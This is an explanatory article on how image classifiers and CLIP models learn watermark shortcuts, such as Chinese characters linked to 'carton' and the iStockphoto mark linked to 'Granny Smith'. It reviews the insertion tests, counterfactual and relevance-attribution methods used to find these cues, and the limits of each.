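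The networks fall somewhere between the two hypotheses, a detector of watermarks and a detector of one fixed pattern. The object hypothesis requires them to respond across different wordings, heights and scripts, but they do so only across wordings and heights. "Chinese-character watermark" is a reasonable name for the cue if it describes the pictures that trigger the response, but it would be an overstatement if it implied that the networks recognise Chinese writing as such.

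### Leaving out the most sensitive units

Developers often reuse an ImageNet network for a new task by replacing its last layer and keeping the others fixed. They train the new linear layer on the values that the late-layer units produce for the new pictures. If some of these units respond to Chinese characters, the outputs for the new classes can respond to them too, even if none of the new pictures has a watermark. For example, a unit that responds to both Chinese characters and thin strokes may receive a large positive weight for "spider", and a watermark would then raise the "spider" output.

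Bykov and colleagues propose leaving out the units that respond most to Chinese strings. They ranked the roughly 2,200 late-layer units of DenseNet-161 by their d for these strings. They then trained a new last layer on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes, and repeated this without the most sensitive 0.5%, 1%, 2% and so on, up to half of the units, keeping all other training settings the same.

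Leaving out 0.5% of the units, or about 11, considerably reduced the highest d among the 256 new class outputs. Leaving out up to 10%, or about 220 units, caused no significant loss of accuracy. The AUROCs of the new classes also moved closer together, so fewer classes responded strongly in either direction.

The method works because a linear layer can't use a value it doesn't receive. It also takes little compute, since it requires no change to the original network and no retraining of its earlier layers. Leaving out the first 11 units made a large difference, which suggests that a small part of the layer carries much of the strongest response. But weaker responses remain spread over other units, which is presumably why leaving out more of them helped further.

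The researchers used Chinese strings both to choose the units and to measure the improvement, so the result doesn't show that the new classifier became less sensitive to other marks. A developer has to know about a cue before ranking units by it. The method also doesn't change the original ImageNet classifier, whose "carton" output is still sensitive to the characters.

Removing units may also reduce accuracy more on some tasks than on Caltech-256, whose classes are mostly everyday objects and animals. Achtibat and colleagues warn that removing a filter can harm classes that use it legitimately, as "puma" does for whiskers, and suggest correcting only the affected classes. A network that reads Chinese signs or finds hairline cracks in concrete might need the units that this remedy removes. Average accuracy could also hide a loss in a few classes, so developers should check each class's accuracy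 before and after removing units.

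## The iStockphoto watermark and the class "Granny Smith"

ImageNet networks also respond to a watermark in Latin letters. They associate the mark of the stock-photo agency iStockphoto with the class "Granny Smith", a green apple. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found this without heatmaps in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*. They used an algorithm that changes a photograph until a network gives it a different label. When the new label was "Granny Smith", text-like shapes appeared in the pictures.

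### Changing a photograph to get a different label

A *visual counterfactual explanation* is a changed version of a photograph that stays close to the original but receives a different label. The researcher chooses the new label, or *target class*, and a limit on how far the picture may change. The algorithm then looks for the picture x within this limit that has the highest probability of the target class k:

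maximise log p(k | x), subject to ‖x − x₀‖_p ≤ ε

Here x₀ is the original photograph and ε is the limit. All colour values must also stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid image. The distance between the two pictures is

‖x − x₀‖_p = ( Σ_i |x_i − x₀ᵢ|^p )^(1/p)

where i runs over all the colour values. Boreiko and colleagues chose p = 1.5 and usually set ε to 50. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this is enough to change about 350 of the 150,528 colour values from one extreme to the other, or to change every value by a little under 2%.

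The choice of p determines whether the algorithm makes a few large changes or many small ones. At each step, it calculates how strongly the target's log probability responds to each colour value. Write w_i for this response. Apart from the limits at 0 and 1, the best change to value i is proportional to

|w_i|^(1/(p − 1))

A value with ten times the response gets ten times the change when p = 2 (an exponent of 1) and a hundred times the change when p = 1.5 (an exponent of 2). With the lower p, most of the allowed change therefore goes to the parts of the picture that matter most for the target class, and the rest hardly changes. As p approaches 1, nearly all of it goes to the few most responsive values, which change until they reach an extreme.

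The pictures in the paper match this. With p = 2 the changes spread over the background, and with p = 1 single pixels took on unnatural colours. In one example, where the algorithm turned a Samoyed into a Pomeranian, the changes were on average about 78 pixels away from the dog with p = 2, but only about 3 pixels away with p = 1.5.

The algorithm moves the picture part of the way towards the best change, recalculates the responses and repeats this 75 times. It runs this search from five random starting points and keeps the picture with the highest probability.

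### Why the method needs a robust network

This search is almost the same as the one attackers use to fool a classifier. In an ordinary network, a faint pattern that looks like noise can change the label, and a person can't tell from the result what the network has learned. When Boreiko and colleagues tried their method on an ordinary ResNet-50, the probability of the target class became high, but no recognisable feature of that class appeared.

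They therefore used a ResNet-50 trained on such misleading pictures with their correct labels, a procedure known as *adversarial training*. They then fine-tuned it to resist changes under several distance measures. Small meaningless patterns have much less effect on such a network, so the algorithm has to add something visible.

But the robust network labelled only 57.5% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 76.0% for the ordinary ResNet-50. A cue that appears in its counterfactuals may not affect more accurate networks, so the researchers also had to test those networks.

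### Lettering on a bell pepper

The robust network correctly labelled one of the photographs as a bell pepper with a probability of 0.95. After the algorithm changed the photograph, the network labelled it "Granny Smith" with a probability of 0.94, and the picture contained shapes resembling text. The researchers report consistently finding such shapes when "Granny Smith" was the target.

A heatmap of the original photograph could not have shown this, because the photograph had no lettering to highlight. Finding the cue with heatmaps would have required looking at apple photographs that carried the watermark. The counterfactual gives some idea of the cue's shape as well as its location.

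*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) adds that counterfactuals can reveal changes in colour or image quality that attribution may miss. They can also alter a watermark already in the picture. In an example from Delzer and Bender, the target was "smiling", but the algorithm left the person's mouth unchanged and made a watermark more opaque. This suggests that the classifier was using the watermark and that its opacity mattered.

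A counterfactual shows a change that raises the target's probability a lot for a small distance, which does not tell us how much the network relies on a cue in real photographs. Thin strokes add little distance. Changing 300 pixels by half the full range in all three colours fits within the limit of 50, while recolouring a fruit that covers 10,000 pixels by a fifth of the range would take almost four times the limit. Lettering could therefore appear in the counterfactual even if the apple's colour is much stronger evidence for the network.

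Distance in pixels is also a poor measure of how many things have changed. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) instead compares the two pictures after a separate network has turned each into a list of d numbers describing its content. If Δ is the difference between the lists, the measure is

( √d − ‖Δ‖₁ / ‖Δ‖₂ ) / ( √d − 1 )

It equals 1 if only one number changes and 0 if all of them change by the same amount. Recolouring an apple could then count as a small change even though it affects thousands of pixels.

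### Watermarks in the training photographs

Almost none of the "Granny Smith" training photographs contain ordinary text, so Boreiko and colleagues suspected watermarks. They checked all 1,300 photographs and found watermarks on 90 (7%), including 53 (4% of the class) with the iStockphoto mark.

The researchers write that several ImageNet classes contain watermarked pictures, but that only "Granny Smith" seems to have such a large share with the same type of mark. They don't give counts for other classes. They may be right about the iStockphoto mark, but the claim is doubtful for watermarks in general, since "carton" pictures often carry the same line of Chinese characters.

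A share of 4% is small compared with that of the source tag, which appears on a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007. But a mark that appears on few pictures of a class can still be a useful cue if it is rarer in other classes. Suppose each of the other 999 classes had one picture with the iStockphoto mark. A picture with the mark would then have a 5% chance of belonging to the class "Granny Smith", compared with 0.1% for a random picture.

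The small share limits how much the mark can improve the network's test score. If the mark is equally common in the test photographs, only about one in 25 Granny Smith pictures has it. The shortcut would therefore cause errors mainly when the mark appears on pictures of other things.

### Adding the mark to other photographs

Boreiko and colleagues tested this by adding a simulated iStockphoto watermark to the test photographs. On the bell pepper, the mark alone changed the robust network's label to "Granny Smith", with a probability of 0.65. This is more direct evidence than the counterfactual, in which the algorithm could change anything. But a bell pepper is smooth and shiny like an apple, so the photograph may already have contained some evidence for that class.

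They then measured the effect on the whole test set for three networks: the robust ResNet-50, the ordinary ResNet-50 and Noisy Student EfficientNet-B7, a more accurate network trained partly on the 300 million pictures in Google's private JFT-300M collection. They report both recall and *precision*, the share of pictures the network labels "Granny Smith" that show one.

| Network | Accuracy, all classes | "Granny Smith" precision | "Granny Smith" recall | Other pictures labelled "Granny Smith" |
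|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 73.3% → 70.0% | 14 → 27 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 93.3% → 83.3% | 3 → 22 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 93.3% → 93.3% | 3 → 13 |

The paper gives the percentages but not the counts in the last column. The counts assume that the test set contained 30 Granny Smiths, which fits all the percentages and the size of the test set. The researchers set aside 20,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs to calibrate the networks' probabilities, which left 30,000 for testing, or about 30 for each of the 1,000 classes.

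For the ordinary ResNet-50, precision fell by 37 percentage points because the network labelled 19 more pictures of other things "Granny Smith", out of almost 30,000. So few errors had such a large effect because the class has only 30 correct pictures. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call a cue *harmful* if it is enough to produce the label when the object is missing. By this definition the iStockphoto mark is harmful, but only in a very small fraction of pictures.

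The increase still needs an explanation, because the watermark did not shift predictions towards all classes equally. The ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 13.7 percentage points, or about 4,100 more errors. If these had spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, "Granny Smith" would have gained about 4 of them instead of 19. An even spread would have given it about 2 instead of 13 for the robust network, and less than 1 instead of 10 for EfficientNet-B7.

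Boreiko and colleagues attribute the general loss of accuracy to the lines in the watermark, which resemble features of classes such as "bow", "safety pin" and "reel". They argue that the mark has no features typical of a Granny Smith, so the network must have learned to connect the two from the training photographs. This is plausible, especially since the counterfactuals had already pointed to lettering before the researchers counted the watermarks. But they don't report how many pictures the network reclassified as "bow" or "reel", or whether classes without the mark in their training pictures gained as many pictures as "Granny Smith" did.

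Recall provides no further support for the idea that the mark counts as evidence for "Granny Smith". If it did, adding it to real Granny Smiths should help the network find them. The robust network missed 8 of the 30 without the mark and 9 with it. The ordinary ResNet-50 went from 2 missed to 5, although the researchers describe the number of missed apples as unchanged. The mark may have covered part of the apple or raised the scores of other classes more than the score for "Granny Smith".

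### Whether other networks learned the cue

EfficientNet-B7 was affected too, so the researchers suggest that JFT-300M also contains these watermarked apples. But Noisy Student training also uses ImageNet's labelled photographs, so EfficientNet-B7 could have learned the cue from the same 53 pictures as the other networks.

In the insertion test, the ordinary ResNet-50 gained more false "Granny Smith" labels than the robust one, which suggests that ordinary networks also respond to the cue. Robust networks may depend more on such cues in general, though. Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs for 100 ImageNet classes that contained a misleading cue but not the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. They measured how well each network's probabilities separated these from photographs of the object. The mean AUROC was 0.630 for a robust ResNet-50 and 0.851 for an ordinary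 one. However, they had used the robust network to find the cues, which probably made it look worse in the comparison.

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) later introduced a way to generate counterfactuals for ordinary networks too. The method adds noise to the photograph, then uses an image generator to remove it step by step. Each step steers the picture towards the target class while keeping it close to the original. An ordinary network's gradient is too noisy to steer by, so the method uses the gradient of a robust network, rotated if necessary to within 30 degrees of the ordinary network's gradient.

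With this method, lettering appeared again for the robust network, so the original result does not depend on a single way of generating the pictures. The lettering did not appear for two networks with higher accuracy, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt. Augustin and colleagues note that both were first trained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger version of ImageNet, which might have weakened the cue, but they say this needs more analysis.

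The missing lettering is only weak evidence that the mark does not affect these two networks. A counterfactual contains the changes the search selected. If a network has good features for apples, the search may reach a high probability through those features, even if lettering would also raise it. The researchers could have checked by adding the iStockphoto mark to the test photographs, as in the earlier study.

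### One company's mark or watermarks in general

Boreiko and colleagues describe the cue as "watermark text", but the only mark they added to the test photographs was iStockphoto's. Their results therefore show that this mark can lead to the label "Granny Smith". The object hypothesis requires that another agency's mark would do the same, which their results don't show.

The network could have learned the shapes of the iStockphoto mark from 53 training photographs, or a broader cue common to most of the 90 watermarked ones. The counterfactuals slightly favor the broader cue, because the researchers describe the shapes as text-like and don't report that they spelled the company's name. But an algorithm that stops at a fixed distance may produce only a rough version of a specific logo, so illegible letters are not strong evidence for it.

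The results do not rule out the pattern hypothesis either. The loss of accuracy in other classes suggests that the networks respond to the mark's lines simply as lines, at least when they confuse it with a bow or a safety pin. Thin, pale strokes across a picture could likewise be enough to raise the score for "Granny Smith".

Variation tests like those proposed for the horse tag could separate these possibilities by using another agency's logo, the letters of "iStockphoto" in a different order, or strokes that are not writing in place of the watermark. The original watermark added only 10 to 19 false labels, so the researchers would need to compare each photograph's "Granny Smith" score with and without each mark instead of counting labels.

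## One watermark over the whole ImageNet test set, and larger pretrained models

Boreiko and colleagues tested the iStockphoto mark on three networks, all trained on ImageNet's labels. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested a Chinese watermark on a much wider range of models, including several pretrained on unlabelled or captioned pictures. They laid the same line of characters over all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and called the result ImageNet-W. Every model was less accurate overall on ImageNet-W but recognised more cartons.

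### A line of characters across the middle

The overlay repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut", 捷径, three times in thin, white, half-transparent type. On a 224 by 224 pixel picture, the font size is 36, so the six characters stretch about 216 pixels across. The top of the line is 40% of the way down. Every pixel under a stroke moves halfway towards white, so the characters stand out on a dark photograph and almost vanish on a white background.

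Li and colleagues modelled the overlay on the mark in ImageNet's carton pictures. The mark contains the names of carton factories or their contact people. Many of the training pictures of cartons have it, but none of the 50 validation pictures do. If a tenth of the training pictures had the mark and the validation pictures came from the same sources, the chance of finding none among 50 would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The validation pictures therefore probably came from somewhat different sources.

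As a result, the mark can't raise a network's ImageNet score the way the source tag raised the score for "horse" in PASCAL VOC 2007, and it may even lower the score. A standard ResNet-50 labels only 48% of the validation cartons correctly, compared with 76% of all pictures, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the missing mark. Cartons may also be hard to tell from crates and packets.

### Accuracy lost and cartons gained

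Li and colleagues mainly measure the change in accuracy over all 1,000 classes and the change in accuracy on "carton" alone. With the overlay, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while the number of cartons it labelled correctly rose from 24 to 44 out of 50. The average probability of "carton" over all the pictures rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%. The pictures that the network newly labelled "carton" included a hen, an ostrich and a tiger shark.

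These results are much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the loss of accuracy that Anders and colleagues measured, because they show a shift towards one particular class. But the network made more than 13,000 additional errors, and other causes probably produced most of them. Over 50,000 pictures, the extra probability of "carton" adds up to only about 3,800 pictures, although probabilities don't convert exactly into labels.

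Some pictures may have moved to other classes that respond to Chinese characters, such as "broom" and "safe". The strokes may also have made objects harder to recognise, as the watermark did for Clark and colleagues' cat and dog models. Li and colleagues treat the overall drop as a measure of reliance on the shortcut, but it also includes any errors made because objects were harder to recognise.

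Li and colleagues report an average drop of 10.7 percentage points across 19 models. Bykov and colleagues cite 10.6% from an earlier version, posted as a preprint in December 2022. The rounded values for the 19 models average 10.9. This difference is unimportant, but the average depends heavily on the choice of models. Seven of the 19 are versions of ResNet-50, with an average drop of 19.0 points, and the other 12 average 6.2. The average for the longer list of 32 models in the supplement is 9.1.

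### Other words and other scripts

Li and colleagues also tried six other texts on ResNet-50. The table shows the changes in percentage points. The last column covers only 50 carton images, so each image accounts for 2 points.

| Text | Script | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, "carton" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut" three times | Chinese | −26.6 | +40 |
| The numbers one to six | Chinese | −6.1 | +22 |
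| "Shortcut" | Japanese | −2.7 | +18 |
| "Shortcut" twice | Korean | −12.3 | +34 |
| "Shortcut" | Latin | −6.4 | +8 |
| "abcdefghijkl" | Latin | −5.5 | +4 |
| "Shortcut" | Arabic | −7.8 | +4 |

Watermarks lowered accuracy even when their text did not name a carton factory, which partly supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that the presence of a watermark matters, rather than its content. But the size of the drop varied tenfold between texts. The researchers suggest that complex characters had a larger effect because they look more like the original mark.

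The two Chinese texts support the pattern hypothesis. Both have six characters of the same width, but the numbers have 19 strokes in total and the original overlay has 57. The numbers, with a third of the strokes, produced less than a quarter of the overall drop and about half the gain on "carton".

Stroke density doesn't explain everything, though. The Japanese text has only 16 strokes, but it added nine correctly labelled cartons, while the 12 Latin letters added two. Those letters are narrower, but together they covered nearly as much of the picture as the six Chinese characters, so text width can't explain the difference between the scripts. The network seems to respond to features that Chinese, Japanese and Korean writing share, such as short, straight strokes arranged in square blocks, and more strongly when the strokes are dense.

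This evidence comes from one network and 50 carton images, and Li and colleagues report no test with strokes that aren't writing. The overall drop in accuracy is also a poor predictor of how many more images the network labels "carton". The word "shortcut" in Latin script reduced accuracy more than the Japanese word did but added fewer than half as many "carton" predictions.

### Models that learned from other pictures

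A supervised network could have learned to associate the mark with cartons from ImageNet's labels. Li and colleagues tested whether models trained in other ways avoid this. MoCo v3 learns to match two altered versions of the same picture, and MAE learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. Neither needs labels during pretraining. SWAG learned to predict the hashtags of 3.6 billion Instagram pictures.

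CLIP consists of two networks trained on pictures with captions. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a text, and training makes the lists for matching pairs more similar. To classify a picture, a researcher writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a carton", and chooses the class whose caption has the list most similar to the picture's. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

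The results below are again changes in percentage points. The last column is the change in the average probability of "carton" over all the pictures.

| Model | Pictures used before any ImageNet labels | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, "carton" | Probability of "carton" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | None | −26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
| MoCo v3, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −20.7 | +44 | +2.94 |
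| Supervised ViT-L | None | −6.2 | +34 | +0.82 |
| MAE, ViT-L | ImageNet | −4.4 | +22 | +0.50 |
| SWAG, ViT-L, only last layer trained on ImageNet | Instagram | −5.7 | +6 | +0.23 |
| SWAG, ViT-L, fully fine-tuned on ImageNet | Instagram | −3.2 | +20 | +0.24 |
| CLIP, ViT-L | OpenAI's web collection | −4.4 | +12 | +0.01 |
| CLIP, ViT-L | LAION-400M | −4.9 | +12 | +0.03 |
| CLIP, ViT-H | LAION-2B | −3.6 | +16 | +0.03 |

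The result for MoCo v3 shows that a network can learn to detect the characters without labels. Only its last layer was trained on ImageNet's labels, and that layer can use only what the rest of the network already represents. The matching task may even lead the network to represent such a mark, because a line of characters across the whole picture appears in almost any crop and so helps the network recognise two crops as a pair.

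However, MoCo v3, MAE and SWAG were all trained on ImageNet's labels before the test, so each could have learned from them to connect the characters with "carton". The SWAG results suggest that this training matters. In all four SWAG architectures that Li and colleagues tested, the gain on "carton" was three to seven pictures out of 50 larger after full fine-tuning than after training only the last layer, and the overall drop in accuracy was smaller. Fine-tuning may have strengthened the link with "carton" while making the models less vulnerable to overlays in general, though the fine-tuned versions also process larger pictures, which may have helped them.

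CLIP is the most interesting case because it classified the pictures without any training on ImageNet's labels. Li and colleagues tested four versions. With the overlay, three of them labelled six more cartons correctly, and the fourth labelled eight more. They also found carton pictures with similar watermarks in LAION, the public collection of captioned web pictures used to train three of the versions. They suggest that CLIP learned the shortcut from LAION, and describe it as the first real example of a shortcut in a dataset with billions of pictures.

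This is plausible, but they show examples without counting them, and they did not train a version of CLIP without such pictures. A gain of six pictures is also small. When Li and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a newer set with only ten cartons, two of the four versions gained none. The probability of "carton" on those ten pictures still rose for all four, by 4 to 19 points.

CLIP also used the characters differently from ResNet-50. For the version trained on LAION-400M, the average probability of "carton" rose by only 0.03 points over all the pictures. It rose by 13.76 points on the 50 real cartons, which make up one picture in a thousand but contributed 0.014 points, nearly half of the overall increase. The characters helped CLIP recognise actual cartons but almost never led it to label something else "carton", so its overall loss of 4.9 points must have other causes.

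### Text that makes two pictures similar

Li and colleagues started from a known mark. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, instead used relevance attribution to look for shortcuts in models trained without class labels. They later published a version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2025), but the figures below come from the preprint.

Such a model often has no class score for LRP to divide up. It only turns a picture x into a list of features Φ_k(x). But one can measure how similar two pictures are to the model by multiplying their features and adding up the products:

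y = Σ_k Φ_k(x) Φ_k(x′)

The researchers used a method called *BiLRP* to divide this similarity among pairs of places, one in each picture. It first applies ordinary LRP to every feature in both pictures. If R_p(k) is the relevance of place p in the first picture for feature k, and R′_q(k) is the relevance of place q in the second, then the pair receives

R_pq = Σ_k R_p(k) R′_q(k)

Suppose one feature has the value 3 in the first picture and 2 in the second, so it adds 6 to the similarity. LRP traces the 3 to a logo (2) and a truck (1), and the 2 to a logo (1.5) and a truck (0.5). The pair of logos receives 2 × 1.5 = 3, half of the similarity, and the pair of trucks receives only 0.5. The other 2.5 goes to pairs that combine a logo with a truck. Two pictures of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, so the researchers added up the values within larger patches and left out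 those near zero. Like a heatmap, the result doesn't show which properties of the patches matter.

BiLRP showed that the similarity CLIP computed between two pictures of garbage trucks depended on a printed logo in the bottom-left corner, apparently the yellow watermark that Anders and colleagues had found earlier. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models trained only on pictures, relied on the truck instead.

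Kauffmann and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on each model's features to distinguish eight kinds of truck. As an insertion test, they added a similar logo to all 400 test pictures.

| Features | Accuracy without added logo | Accuracy with added logo |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 83.8% | 83.2% |

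With the logo, CLIP's classifier got 18 fewer pictures right, while the others got at most two fewer right. Of its 78 errors with the logo, 43 (55.1%) were pictures of other trucks that it labelled "garbage truck". For the other three models the share was below 15%, about what one would expect if errors were spread evenly over the classes. This is good evidence that CLIP's classifier had learned to associate the logo with garbage trucks.

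The classifier learned this association from the labelled truck pictures, but CLIP supplied a feature that made it easy to learn. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that such shortcuts come more from how a model learns than from the data. Captions often repeat words visible in a picture, so representing printed text helps CLIP match captions to pictures. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn from crops, which often leave out a logo in the corner. This would also fit MoCo v3's strong response to Li and colleagues' characters, since these run across the middle of the picture. But CLIP also learned from different pictures, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

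The researchers also removed CLIP's dependence on the logo by changing the network. In an early layer, they switched off the five feature maps (filter outputs) that responded most to text, then built the classifier on what remained. Its accuracy was 85.2% without the added logo and 85.0% with it. When they switched off 20 maps, both accuracies fell to 81.2%, so some of those filters were useful for recognising trucks.

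Filters in such an early layer respond to small groups of pixels and can't recognise a word. But later layers need the strokes these filters detect, so switching the filters off would also disable a later feature that recognised whole words or logos. Their early position therefore doesn't by itself support the pattern hypothesis.

### Printed annotations on chest X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues found a similar dependence on text in PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on medical images and their captions. For pairs of chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients, BiLRP traced the similarity to printed annotations instead of the lungs. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, published by the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, attributes this to CLIP, from which PubMedCLIP inherited its response to text.

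The researchers trained a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP's features, using X-rays from two collections. One came from a single hospital and contained only patients without COVID-19. The other came from many sources and contained patients with and without it. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the COVID-negative cases from the mixed collection (10 of 25) and in none of the 45 from the hospital.

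This shows that the classifier treated the two collections very differently. In the heatmaps, annotations in the upper right corner counted against COVID-19, and other annotations counted for it, so printed text is a plausible explanation. But the researchers don't report removing the annotations and measuring the false alarms again. The classifier may also have told the collections apart by something other than printed text, as was possible with Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues' mammograms. The evidence for a text shortcut is much weaker here than it is for the garbage trucks.

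*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) found that training on images and text made chest X-ray models rely less on added symbols. The researchers gave each of five labels its own symbol and added symbols to 90% of the training images. In nine out of ten of these, the symbols matched the correct labels. They then tested the models on images with correct symbols and on images with incorrect ones. The result may differ from CLIP's because medical reports wouldn't normally mention an added symbol, while web captions often repeat the words in a picture.

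### What "watermark" refers to in an image-text model

Calling CLIP's cue a "watermark" is more ambiguous than it is for ResNet-50, because CLIP can recognize some written words. The model could be responding to the words themselves or to the look of text laid over a photograph, or it could have learned which kind of web page such pictures come from. For example, a line of Chinese characters across a product photograph may be a good sign that the caption comes from a wholesale listing, whatever the characters mean.

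The first explanation is unlikely for "carton", because the characters in Li and colleagues' overlay mean "shortcut". Their results don't distinguish between the other two. CLIP responded to the overlay mainly in pictures of real cartons. It may have learned to recognise wholesale listings, which a marked picture of a hen doesn't much resemble. Or it may respond weakly to the characters, so that they matter only when the picture already contains a box. Li and colleagues tried other texts only on ResNet-50, so it isn't known whether CLIP would respond to Korean or to random strokes.

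For the garbage trucks, it is still unclear which feature of the logo the classifier used. Kauffmann and colleagues added a logo similar to the original, so the classifier could have used its words, its shape or the presence of any print in that corner. Replacing the letters with others in the same style would show whether the wording matters.

CLIP can compare a picture with any caption, which allows a test that isn't possible with an ordinary classifier. If the characters indicate a type of web page, adding them should make a picture more similar to "a product photo from a wholesale website", which doesn't mention a carton. If the meaning of the words matters, the Chinese word for "carton" should raise the carton score more than the word for "shortcut" in equally dense characters. If the look of an overlay matters, the same characters should have less effect when they appear to be printed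 on the box.

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that separates these explanations. The closest was *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?* (2025), which placed the word "MARK", the symbols "###" or a filled box over documents and asked models questions about the text. That comparison is useful, but the marks interfered with reading the document, and the models had not learned to associate them with particular answers.

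## Cats and dogs with planted watermarks: do heatmaps show what a model learned?

Researchers first noticed several of these cues, including the horse tag, in heatmaps. A watermark may be bright in a heatmap because the model learned to associate it with a label, or just because it is conspicuous, with sharp edges and paler pixels than its surroundings. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart using ordinary photographs, because they don't know beforehand what the model has learned from them. Clark and colleagues therefore planted a watermark and controlled how much it revealed about the label. The heatmaps highlighted the watermark to a similar degree whether or not it was informative.

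### The same animals with three distributions of the mark

The researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and shrank them to 128 by 128 pixels. Their watermark was a pale, translucent logo with a line of text at the top centre. It covered 1,983 pixels, about 12% of the picture. They made three datasets from the same photographs:

- a *confounded* set, with the mark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats
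- a *balanced* set, with the mark on half of each
- a set without any watermarks

In the confounded set, the mark is a useful but imperfect cue. A classifier that used only the mark would reach an AUROC of 0.80, because it would rank a random dog above a random cat in 64% of pairs and tie them in 32%.

On each dataset, Clark and colleagues trained a small network 25 times, using five random divisions of the photographs and five random starting points. The network had three convolutional layers (which apply filters across the picture) and two fully connected layers. They tested the trained networks on all three kinds of test set, and the table shows the average AUROC.

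| Training set | Confounded test set | Balanced test set | Test set without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks relied on the mark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on the balanced set, where half the cats and half the dogs had the mark and it no longer indicated a dog. AUROC fell less on pictures without watermarks because it depends only on how the pictures rank. Removing every mark lowers the "dog" scores of the pictures that had one, but it also means that no cat ranks too high because of a mark, as marked cats do in the balanced set.

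### How much relevance fell on the mark

Clark and colleagues then computed heatmaps for the 1,440 photographs in a test set, once with the mark on every picture and once without it. They used five attribution methods. Two were versions of LRP. LRP-ε is the basic proportional rule with a small stabilising term, and LRP-αβ weights evidence for and against the label separately. Integrated Gradients follows the score as the picture changes gradually from a reference image, usually black, to the photograph. Gradient SHAP is a randomised version of Integrated Gradients. Deconvolution passes the output back through the network and keeps only the positive signals at each step.

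For each heatmap they computed the *relative importance on the watermark* (RIW):

RIW = (average absolute relevance per pixel of the mark) / (average absolute relevance per pixel of the whole picture)

A value of 1 means that the mark's pixels received as much relevance as the average pixel. The mark covers 12% of the picture, so a value of 2 means that it received about 24% of the total relevance, and the highest possible value is about 8.3.

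If heatmaps mainly show which features a model has learned to associate with a label, RIW should be much higher for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones. If they mainly highlight conspicuous structure, RIW should depend on whether the picture contains the mark and hardly at all on the training set. The table shows average RIW for pictures with the mark, cats and dogs combined. The last two columns give the share of variation in RIW that each factor explained.

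| Method | RIW, confounded | RIW, balanced | RIW, no watermarks in training | Explained by presence of the mark | Explained by confounded or balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 54% | 3% |

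Without the mark, the same area had an RIW between 1.0 and 1.2. Adding the mark therefore made the area stand out in every case, including for networks that had learned nothing about the mark. Placing the mark at random positions gave similar results. Someone looking at one heatmap from one network could not tell from the bright logo whether the network was using it as a shortcut.

However, the 3% figure understates how informative the heatmaps were. Clark and colleagues calculated it from pictures with and without the mark together. The training set could hardly affect RIW in the unmarked pictures, and the large difference between the two kinds of picture added to the total variation. A rough estimate for the marked pictures alone, based on the published averages and standard errors, is that confounded or balanced training explains about 9% of the variation for deconvolution, 10% or 11%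 for Gradient SHAP and Integrated Gradients, 15% for LRP-ε and 19% for LRP-αβ. (The same calculation for all the pictures reproduces the published 3% for both versions of LRP.) This is still a weak signal for judging a single heatmap, but someone comparing many heatmaps from both networks would notice the difference.

The watermark was also only moderately informative, and the confounded networks still relied on the animals, since they reached an AUROC of 0.86 without watermarks. If every dog image and no cat image had carried the mark, the confounded and balanced networks would probably have differed more.

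Taking absolute values may have hidden another difference. A confounded network should treat the mark as evidence for "dog", while a balanced network may treat some of the mark's strokes as evidence for "dog" and others as evidence against it. Clark and colleagues took absolute values because they wanted to measure importance in general rather than for one class, but someone looking for a shortcut would want to know which class the mark supports.

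### Why an unfamiliar mark was brightest

The training set did have one considerable effect. When Clark and colleagues compared all three training sets, the choice of set explained 8% to 31% of the variation in RIW. The networks trained without watermarks had the highest RIW with every method, so treating the brightest watermark as a sign of a shortcut would have singled out networks that could not have learned one.

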